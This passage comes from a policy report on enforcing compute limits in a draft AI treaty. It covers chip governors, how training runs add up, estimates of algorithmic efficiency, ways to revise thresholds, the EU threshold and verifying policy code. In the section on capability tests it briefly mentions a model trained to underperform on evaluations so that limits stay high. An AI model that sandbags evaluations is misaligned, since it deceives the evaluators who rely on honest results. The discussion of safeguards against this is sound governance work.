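After a power cut, the governor could avoid undercounting by treating the chip as having run at peak speed since the last save. With hourly saves, this could add as much as 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP to the total for 10,000 H100s, or 3.6% of the model draft's ban threshold. Saving every minute would reduce this to 0.06%. The governor could also record in advance the most computation the chip could do in the next minute, then correct the figure afterwards. A power cut would then leave the total slightly too high but never too low.

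The governor also needs a response when it finds an outdated record. *Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes detecting a rollback from resisting one. A system that only detects rollbacks will never use old data, but it may have to stop permanently if it can't recover the latest version, whereas a resistant system recovers that version and continues. Keshavarzi and colleagues designed an algorithm that recovers the data from copies on other machines without using monotonic counters, as long as rollbacks do not happen too often. Governors in a cluster could hold copies of one another's allowances in the same way.

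### Replaced chips and resets

Chips in large clusters fail regularly and have to be replaced. Petrie and Aarne's log works well for this, because the replacement chip starts a new session and the old session stays in the other governors' logs. Replacement is harder in a fixed set, because its chips connect only to the original members. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists secure replacement as an open research question.

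A total tied to one chip must be deliberately transferred to any chip that replaces it. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how to move a program and its counter to another machine. The new machine's counter starts at zero, and the system adds the old value to it. If a failed chip had used 7 × 10^20 FLOP of its allowance, the replacement's total would start at 7 × 10^20. If the old value does not load correctly, the program stops.

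The old chip must not return to service with its own copy of the allowance. The model draft counts a broken chip as working until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed chips to a trusted facility. They also suggest that each governor log when its chip is on or off, so the owner can explain any gaps to inspectors.

An owner can safely restart a chip and begin a new session at zero, because the restart clears the chip's memory and saved models keep their logs. But resetting a model's total could let the developer exceed the limit. If a model has used 8 × 10^23 FLOP of a 10^24 FLOP limit, a reset allows the developer to use another 10^24, so the finished model could have used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

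Resetting a model's total has the same effect as raising its limit, so it should need at least the same approval. The model draft has no procedure for resets. Governors will sometimes miscount, so the parties will need a way to correct the total. Adding a signed correction would be better than overwriting the original figure, because later inspectors could see both.

### Do successive runs add up?

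Article IV of the model draft sets limits for "any training run" and "any post-training run", but it has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, then post-trains it five times with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Every run is within its limit, but the model has received 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

The wording favours counting the runs separately, because Article II defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", which makes each round its own run. But the post-training limit is meant to prevent large modifications to existing models, which is a reason to count the rounds together, since five rounds of training could modify a model as much as one long round.

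Other parts of the draft reduce the problem. Each run in the example needs both inspectors' approval, and either could refuse because of the earlier runs. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, but outside declared facilities the cluster cap limits how quickly their compute adds up. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take nearly two years to complete a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP.

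A governor using Petrie and Aarne's log would add up the runs by default, because the saved model includes its earlier log. To count each run separately, the governor would subtract the total in the log that came with the starting parameters. The policy has to specify which total to compare with which limit, and whether the fifth round in the example is legal depends on that choice.

| Total to compare | Amount after the fifth round | Limit | Result |
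|---|---|---|---|
| The latest run | 9 × 10^22 | 10^23 | Legal |
| All post-training | 4.5 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Banned |
| The whole model | 1.35 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Banned |

Counting only post-training compute seems closest to what Scher and colleagues want. Limiting the whole model's total would cause problems for models that existed before the treaty. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than 10^24 FLOP, so a whole-model limit would forbid even a minor update that the post-training limit allows. Older models also have no signed logs. The parties could list the fingerprints of known older models and start each one's total at zero on the day the treaty takes effect.

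## Why does a fixed compute limit change its meaning as algorithms improve?

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would weaken over time even if every governor counted correctly and the parties agreed on which runs to add up, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much training compute as its GPT-3 (2020) but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Governors would have recorded roughly the same total for both models.

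### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training computation a developer needs to reach a given capability. Despite the name, better training data improves it as well as better algorithms. Effective compute adjusts a run's size for the gain in efficiency since some starting date:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency gain

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor *r* every year, a run of *F* operations *t* years from now will achieve as much as a run of *F* × *r*^*t* operations today. Even if a treaty fixes *F*, no one controls *r*, and researchers disagree widely about its value.

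### Estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the halving time as 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 2024 study's method assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Ho has since written for Epoch AI that this assumption is clearly false, and that one critic thinks the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

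To find the sources of the gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain.

Two other changes mattered far more, and their benefit grew with the size of the run. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year, at the scale of notable models in 2023 (about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP). The two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain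 may have been only about 20 times.

The larger figure is an extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figure is right only if the trend holds for another five orders of magnitude of compute.

A newer experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data as well as model design. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was 1.57-fold per year. They expect the rate to be higher for frontier models, partly because some improvements help only in larger runs.

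Estimates based on finished models and their test scores are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* the quality of the algorithms and data. Within a family of models trained in the same way, *b* should stay constant, so they used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate *k* at 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times.

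The result depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using only Llama 2 gives a gain of about 4 times a year, using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried the more direct method of looking for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. Those estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they call this method "quite unreliable".

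The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's highest estimate comes from a similar direct method. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025), the model draft's lead author, chose several levels on an index of benchmark scores and tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each one. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of about 60.

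Each trend line is based on only a few models, and one line implies a 30,000-fold gain per year. Epoch AI illustrates how such figures can arise with GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million, over a year, but the difference may only show that xAI used compute inefficiently when training Grok 4. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks.

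Scher repeated the analysis without two models that a critic thought were distorting it. The weighted average fell to 44, but the median stayed at 16. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold gain over the following year, which is a more defensible figure than the 60 in the title. Scher gave an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | What 10^24 FLOP matches after three years |
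|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models with equal benchmark scores | 1.57 times | 4 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Models that predict text equally well | 2.1 times | 9 × 10^24 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Models that predict text equally well | 3 times | 3 × 10^25 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models with equal combined benchmark scores | 6 times | 2 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI | A best guess covering all training | 10 times | 10^27 |
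| Scher, median | Models at the same level of a benchmark index | 16 times | 4 × 10^27 |
| Scher, weighted average | Models at the same level of a benchmark index | 60 times | 2 × 10^29 |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they use different measures. The lower ones mostly concern pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training can make a model much more useful without improving those predictions, so a measure based on prediction misses that gain. Benchmarks capture some of it, but public data on post-training compute is too scarce to estimate its trend reliably.

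The estimates also measure different kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up, which is how little compute later developers need to reproduce a capability that someone has already achieved. Frontier progress is how much more capable a model the leading developers could build with the same compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leader's model.

Developers can reduce a model's counted training compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The saving looks so large because the 3% leaves out the parent's training, and distillation would not by itself have produced a model better than the parent. Ho, Denain and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them lowered the estimate only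 from 6 to 5 times a year, but developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation.

Under the draft treaty, the catch-up rate would matter more at first, because dozens of existing models already exceed the limit. A developer working under the limit could learn from those models' published methods, outputs and parameters for as long as they remained better than its own. After that, the developer would depend on frontier progress. A policy that counted the operations used to train a parent model toward its student's total would restrict this kind of learning, provided that those operations were on record.

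### What happens to the limit

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the model draft's limit. If algorithms have become 3 times more efficient each year since, a developer could now match it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would be legal with both inspectors' signatures. At 10 times a year, the developer would need about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. At 60 times a year, the developer would need about 8 × 10^20 FLOP and wouldn't have to report the run.

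*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two consequences of algorithmic progress for a treaty of this kind. In monitored data centres, a dangerous model may eventually fit under the training limit, so the parties have to lower it. Elsewhere, small unmonitored clusters become more useful. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty allows outside declared facilities, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. If algorithms became 10 times more efficient each year, then after three years that week of computing would achieve as much as 10^25 FLOP did originally, which is ten times the original ban threshold. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

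These calculations assume that past rates of progress would continue under a treaty. They might not, because researchers measured those rates while training runs were growing several times larger every year. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the main improvements help only in large runs, limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers limited to 10^24 FLOP could not get the gains available at 10^26, and might never discover some of them. Their work also shows that measured progress depends heavily on the chosen baseline. A series of growing models with one modern design appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage, and so shows no progress, when compared with ordinary Transformers.

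The limit would probably weaken more slowly than the highest estimates suggest, but it would still weaken. Patel and Han found a gain of about 15 times over six years without larger runs. Much of it came from better selection of training text, which a ban on algorithmic research might not cover. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

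### Computation when a model is used

A training limit also does not count computation done after training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often do better when they run for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though each answer takes much more computation. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match an older kind of model trained with 10^25 FLOP on some tasks.

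Scher estimated efficiency by scoring each model at its highest reasoning setting, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is computation shifted to when the model is used.

The model draft does not limit the running of finished models, so a governor enforcing it would have no limit to check this work against. Barnett notes that if dangerous results required a lot of computation at the time of use, they might be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitored. That protection would also weaken as models took less computation to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the price of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. If the number of chips required fell equally fast, a task that needs 160 chips today would need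 about 16 in two years.

### Faster progress since 2025

Most of the efficiency estimates use data from before AI systems did much of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different analyses put the speed-up between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other laboratories' models reduces it to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

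METR measured capability, so its result does not translate directly into gains in algorithmic efficiency. But if efficiency gains accelerated by the same proportion, the effect on a fixed limit would be large. Doubling the pace squares the yearly factor, so 3 times a year becomes 9 and 10 becomes 100. After three years at 9 times a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 7 × 10^26 FLOP from the start of that period, compared with 3 × 10^25 at 3 times a year.

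The public evidence does not allow a more exact calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this cuts the share of the acceleration due to AI to below half and strengthens the case for a treaty to limit research compute. The model draft's thresholds apply to single training runs, so a laboratory could run any number of experiments, each below 10^22 FLOP, without approval.

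### A limit that follows the frontier

Greater efficiency also helps the developers with the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that as training becomes more efficient, more developers can reach a given capability, but those with the largest budgets can also go further than before and will tend to reach new capabilities first. If a large developer has 100 times as much compute as a small one and both become ten times more efficient, the large developer still has a 100-fold advantage. Results from Gundlach and colleagues strengthen the argument because they suggest that larger runs gain more from new algorithms.

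On this view, a compute threshold can keep serving its purpose if it rises with the compute used in the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this compute grows about fivefold a year. A threshold that started at 10^24 FLOP and kept pace would reach about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP after three years. It would still cover the models most likely to have new abilities, which suits a treaty meant to make developers report and test the most advanced models before release.

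A rising limit does not suit a treaty meant to keep a known dangerous capability out of reach. Suppose that capability first requires 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, a developer could reproduce it three years later with 10^23 FLOP, and a threshold of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would cover neither the new run nor the original one. A rising limit also cannot serve the model draft's aim of preventing superintelligence, because it would permit the larger runs the draft is meant to stop. That aim requires a limit that falls as efficiency improves, and the parties would have to decide how quickly to lower it.

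A hard cap also undermines the argument, which depends on the largest developers staying ahead by using more compute than anyone else. Under the model draft, no developer could use more than 10^24 FLOP in one run. A thousand H100s can perform that much in about 12 days at the speed assumed in the draft, so many smaller developers could afford a run of the maximum size. Developers with the best algorithms and data would then have the advantage.

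Secret algorithmic research could upset a balance between rival states. If one state's research improved efficiency tenfold each year and the other's threefold, the same cap would allow the first state about 37 times as much effective compute as the second after three years. Each state's chip governors would still correctly certify that its runs had stayed below 10^24 FLOP.

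## How could the limits be revised fast enough?

Changing a number in a governor's parameter file is easy, but choosing the new number is harder, and the parties have to do it before better algorithms make the old one obsolete. They could ask experts, fix a timetable in advance, or tie the limit to a measured quantity.

| Method | What the chip needs | Who supplies the figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
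| Expert review | A signed new limit after each review | A panel | Lobbying, and delay between reviews |
| Fixed schedule | A trusted clock and a list of dates and limits | Negotiators, once | The assumed rate may be wrong |
| Efficiency index | A signed index value | A measuring body | Disputes over method, and secret progress |
| Fraction of the largest known run | A signed figure for that run | Developers or their governors | One company's figure moves everyone's limit |
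| Capability test | A signed result or new limit | Evaluators | Developers can hide models or do badly on purpose |

### Reviews, indexes and triggers

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regularly convening an expert panel with the power to change limits quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends two reviews a year. If algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, they would become about 3.2 times more efficient between reviews. If they become 60 times more efficient each year, the gain between reviews would be nearly 8 times. The panel would therefore have to set each limit low enough to still be adequate just before the next review. Because no formula would bind the panel, companies and governments would have a strong incentive to lobby its members.

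The limit could instead follow an index, which looks more objective. It would be 10^24 FLOP divided by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the treaty began, so a fourfold gain would cut it to 2.5 × 10^23. Someone outside the chip would have to measure that gain and sign the result, because the chip's governor only counts operations and cannot determine how much computation an equally capable model needed last year. The governor can check the signature and the date, and it can reject a value that has changed by more than the policy allows, but it cannot verify that the value is correct.

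The parties would find it hard to agree on the measurement. One estimate described earlier, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, had an uncertainty range of 1 to 50 times a year, which would put the next year's limit anywhere between 10^24 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues consider experiments at frontier scale prohibitively expensive and ask whether regulators could fund smaller, targeted ones. The model draft would help a little, because its technical body could examine the code and the finished models from every run above 10^22 FLOP, but the index would still leave out secret improvements. The parties could at least fix the method, the tests and the reference models before anyone knew which side a new value would favour.

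A limit could instead follow the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold at a tenth of that run's compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any model on its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25. Six of the 25 listed models with numerical estimates exceed that. If xAI had kept Grok-3 secret, the largest known run would have been Claude Opus 4's, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold would have been 1.5 × 10^25, which would have covered 18 of the remaining 24 models. Erben and colleagues also suggest using a trend fitted to many models, which would depend less on one company.

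This method suits reporting rules much better than bans. If a treaty banned runs larger than a tenth of the previous year's largest, and everyone obeyed, the limit would fall tenfold every year, regardless of how algorithms changed.

Capability tests could show when a limit has become too loose. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. They would use a broad set of tests, but would not let the tests decide when to stop development, because no test covers dangers that nobody has thought of. They also want a large safety margin to allow for imprecise results. A developer that hopes to keep a high limit has no reason to submit its most efficient model, and could train a model to do badly on the tests. Evaluators would need to choose the models and run the tests themselves.

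### A falling schedule

A schedule needs no new measurement. If the parties expect efficiency to improve by a factor *r* each year, the limit after *t* years is

limit = 10^24 ÷ *r*^*t*

and it reaches 10^22 FLOP after log(100) ÷ log(*r*) years.

| Assumed gain per year | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
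| 10 times | 10^23 | 10^22 | 10^21 | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 years |

At the speed assumed in the model draft, a single H100 could perform 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP, the last figure in the bottom row, in about 80 minutes. Enforcing a treaty that followed that schedule would soon require monitoring individual chips.

A wrong guess about *r* compounds each year. If the schedule assumes an annual factor of 3 when the true factor is 10, the limit after two years is 11 times too high. With the opposite mistake, it is 11 times too low and stops harmless work. Negotiators could correct the rate at a review, so a schedule is more useful as a default between reviews than as a replacement for them.

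The governor also needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back. If the limit falls tenfold each year, a clock that runs one year late would allow the owner ten times the legal limit. Signed timestamps from an outside source would prevent this, but the chip would then depend on regular contact with that source.

Runs already in progress need a separate rule. Suppose the limit falls tenfold a year in quarterly steps, so the first step lowers it from 10^24 to 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer who has used 7 × 10^23 of a planned 9 × 10^23 FLOP would have to stop that day. If the policy instead fixes each run's limit when the run starts, developers will start runs early and keep them open. A reasonable compromise would fix the limit at the start but let it expire after a few months. Erben and colleagues put typical training runs at two to six months and want regulators to consider developers' planning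 before changing a threshold.

### The EU's threshold

The EU AI Act already uses a threshold that can be revised without a new law. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities, and Article 51(3) allows the Commission to update that figure through a delegated act as technology develops.

Pressure to use this power had grown by July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In October its research centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, who recommended 10^26 FLOP because the existing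 figure captured too many models, including some that were a generation old.

Six months later, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), the threshold was still 10^25 and the Commission had not committed to changing it. The rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The EU also amended the Act that year, but *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) attributes the changes to problems such as missing technical standards and national governance. The threshold was therefore probably still 10^25 in December 2026, although the last direct report dates from April.

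The number of models above the threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI lists 33 but names no new ones after mid-2025, so the true figure must be higher. Epoch also could not rule out that another 22 models exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only briefly. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

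The Commission had the legal power to act quickly, so procedure alone does not explain the delay. People who agreed that the threshold was outdated disagreed about its purpose. Limited staff is a reason to raise it as training runs grow, but continuing to cover the same capabilities would mean lowering it. Erben and colleagues add that society may adapt to a capability that was once dangerous, which is another reason to raise the threshold. The Commission can also designate a risky model that falls below the threshold, so an outdated threshold does less harm in the EU than it would on a chip that can only enforce the limit encoded in it.

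Rival states would find the same argument harder to settle, because a new limit could favour one of them. A treaty should state the purpose of each numerical limit, so that states at least begin a review with an agreed aim.

### Thirty-day emergency changes

The model draft has a faster route for emergencies. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General of its technical body can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto that approval.

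Steady progress does not require the limit to be revised this quickly. If efficiency improves 3 times a year, it rises by about 9% in thirty days. At 10 times a year it rises by 21%, and at 60 times by 40%. The power to revise the limit this quickly is more useful against a sudden jump in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If someone published an equally large improvement tomorrow, the Director-General could cut the limit to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP the same day.

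A governor could store the emergency limit with an expiry date and restore the old limit on day 30 unless it had received a signed approval. But Petrie and colleagues suggested policy updates about every three months, so an emergency limit could expire before a chip received it. Governors would have to check for new limits about once a day, or inspectors would have to deliver them by hand.

The draft also leaves three choices to the programmer. First, it does not specify whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on day 31, which could make a temporary power permanent. Second, each Council member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but changes made under the emergency clause remain in effect for thirty days, so it is unclear whether a veto can end one early. Third, the clause covers "changes", not only reductions, so a Director-General who believed that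 the world urgently needed a larger defensive model could arguably raise the limit. A cautious policy would accept only reductions through this route, since nobody can undo a dangerous training run when the thirty days are over.

### When the limits could rise

The draft's restrictions are meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting them, including a research field with years of success in making AI systems safe, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

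In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines gradual increases in the compute limit and judges such conditions by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave states and whether earlier treaties used something similar. A fixed end date is easy to verify but indicates little about risk. Progress in safety research and social preparedness is the most accurate guide but is harder to verify. None of the treaties Finke surveys names a specific achievement that would end the treaty.

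A condition for raising a treaty limit could be met before an AI system's safeguards are reliable, as one of Finke's examples shows. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Some conditions also encourage sabotage. If the limit could rise after a year without serious AI incidents, anyone who opposed the increase could cause an incident to prevent it. A fixed end date would let developers prepare large runs in advance and concentrate their lobbying on the renewal vote.

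Finke proposes postponing the decision. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

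The delay is sensible given how little anyone knows about the right conditions, but at a gain of 3 times a year, a fixed limit would become about 240 times looser over the five years. The parties would need to keep lowering the limit while they decided when to raise it.

A governor could check a date by itself. For every other condition, it would need a signed decision.

### Where lower limits stop working

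When the training limit falls, the limit on unmonitored clusters has to fall too. The 16 H100s that the model draft allows outside declared facilities would take about two years to reach a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only a week to reach one of 10^22 FLOP. To bring that time back up to two years, the cluster limit would have to fall to about a sixth of one H100.

If the limit of 16 H100s were lowered in step with efficiency gains, it would reach a single H100 once efficiency had improved 16-fold. That would take two and a half years if efficiency tripled each year, 14 months if it rose 10-fold a year and eight months if it rose 60-fold a year. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to drop to 8 H100s, but they chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find.

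Koopmanschap and Barten studied which part of enforcement would fail first as thresholds fall, and found that the weak point is finding hidden sites. Monitoring known facilities should keep working fairly well because inspectors check each chip individually. Tracking new chips should too, because only a few companies can make them.

Their evidence comes largely from what a data centre looks like from above:

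| Site size | What an observer could see |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Large cooling equipment, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Electricity records are also less useful for smaller sites, because a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are millions of such businesses.

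Sales records can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

These figures are a problem even for the draft's opening limit of 10^24 FLOP. At the speed the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s reach it in 28 hours, 1,000 in 12 days and 100 in about four months. If the limit fell to 10^22 FLOP, 100 chips could break it in just over a day. Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce either limit, and inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and intelligence work. The 10,000-chip estimate rests on one open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

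Lowering the limit in a policy affects only chips that have governors. Hidden chips would keep working and become more useful with every improvement in algorithms. Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop the hidden stock from growing, but not remove the chips already in it. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would give inspectors more time. If it cut the yearly gain from algorithms from 10 times to 3 times, the cluster limit would take about 30 months to fall to a single H100, instead of 14.

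## How can rival states check that the policy code hides nothing?

Every revised limit would reach the chips as new code or a new parameter file. If American engineers write an update, their Chinese counterparts need to know that it does what the two governments agreed and nothing more. A hidden rule could let the country that wrote the update continue its banned runs or switch off its rival's chips in a crisis.

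An update passes through several stages between the treaty and the chip, and each stage needs its own check. Programmers turn the agreed specification into source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs.

| Question | How a state could cheat | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the specification what the states agreed? | Word it slightly too loosely | People compare it with the treaty |
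| Does the source code meet the specification? | Plant a flaw that looks like a mistake | Code review, testing and formal verification |
| Does the installed binary come from that source code? | Alter the compiler | Independent builds |
| Does the processor run the binary faithfully? | Add hidden circuits | Open designs, inspection of random chips, duplicate processors |

No proof can show that a specification matches what the negotiators meant, but two teams can look for ambiguities by separately programming the same clause and comparing results. Amazon did something similar while developing Cedar. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes feeding millions of random inputs to two versions of the policy engine. The versions gave different lengths for some text because the programmers had counted different units, and the designers eventually dropped the length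 feature as too confusing. The same method could reveal that American and Chinese programmers had read "whichever is higher" differently in the model draft's FLOP rule, but it would not reveal a misreading that both teams shared.

### Readable code that cheats

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest challenged programmers to write a nuclear verification program in C that looked harmless but hid malicious behavior. In the contest's scenario, two fictional states have agreed to dismantle warheads, and their inspectors use a detector that keeps its readings secret, much like the AVNG. The detector's software compares a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum with a reference and outputs only yes or no.

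Contestants wrote the function that makes the comparison. The function had to reject ordinary fakes consistently but accept a warhead without fissile material under special conditions that the host country could arrange. Entries scored higher if they were short and readable, and if a programmer could pass off the flaw as an honest mistake.

Linus Åkesson won the contest with code that the organiser called completely innocent-looking. The contest's sponsor, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms control software, and no consensus on how to develop software that both sides could trust.

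The contest shows that such code is possible, but not how often reviewers would miss it. The judges first read each entry without its author's explanation, but they knew that every program contained a trick. Treaty auditors wouldn't know whether there was one, though they could insist on a simpler version of anything they found hard to follow. A compute limit is also a comparison with a threshold, so even a short program could hide a trick. Writing the limit in Cedar would rule out many of the tricks that C allows, but auditors would still have to check the engine that evaluates it.

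### What a proof can establish

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that code meets its specification. Unlike testing, it can cover every possible input. One of the best-known pieces of formally verified software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory). Aarne and Petrie suggest that an open governor design might use seL4 directly.

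Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that the seL4 team specified how the kernel should behave, then used the program Isabelle to prove that the C code can do nothing else. The proof rules out several common flaws, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the proof would fill 3,500 printed pages.

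Verifying the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of code took about 25 person-years. About 12 of those went on the kernel and most of the rest on tools that later projects could reuse. Klein puts the cost at $350 to $700 per line, so verifying 10,000 lines of governor firmware might cost $3.5 million to $7 million. A government could easily afford that, but the work would not fit into the three months that Petrie and colleagues suggest between updates, so the states would probably reserve this kind of verification for the policy engine.

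Formal proofs suit rivals because nobody has to trust a proof's author. Chinese engineers could check an American proof on their own computers, with a checking program they wrote themselves.

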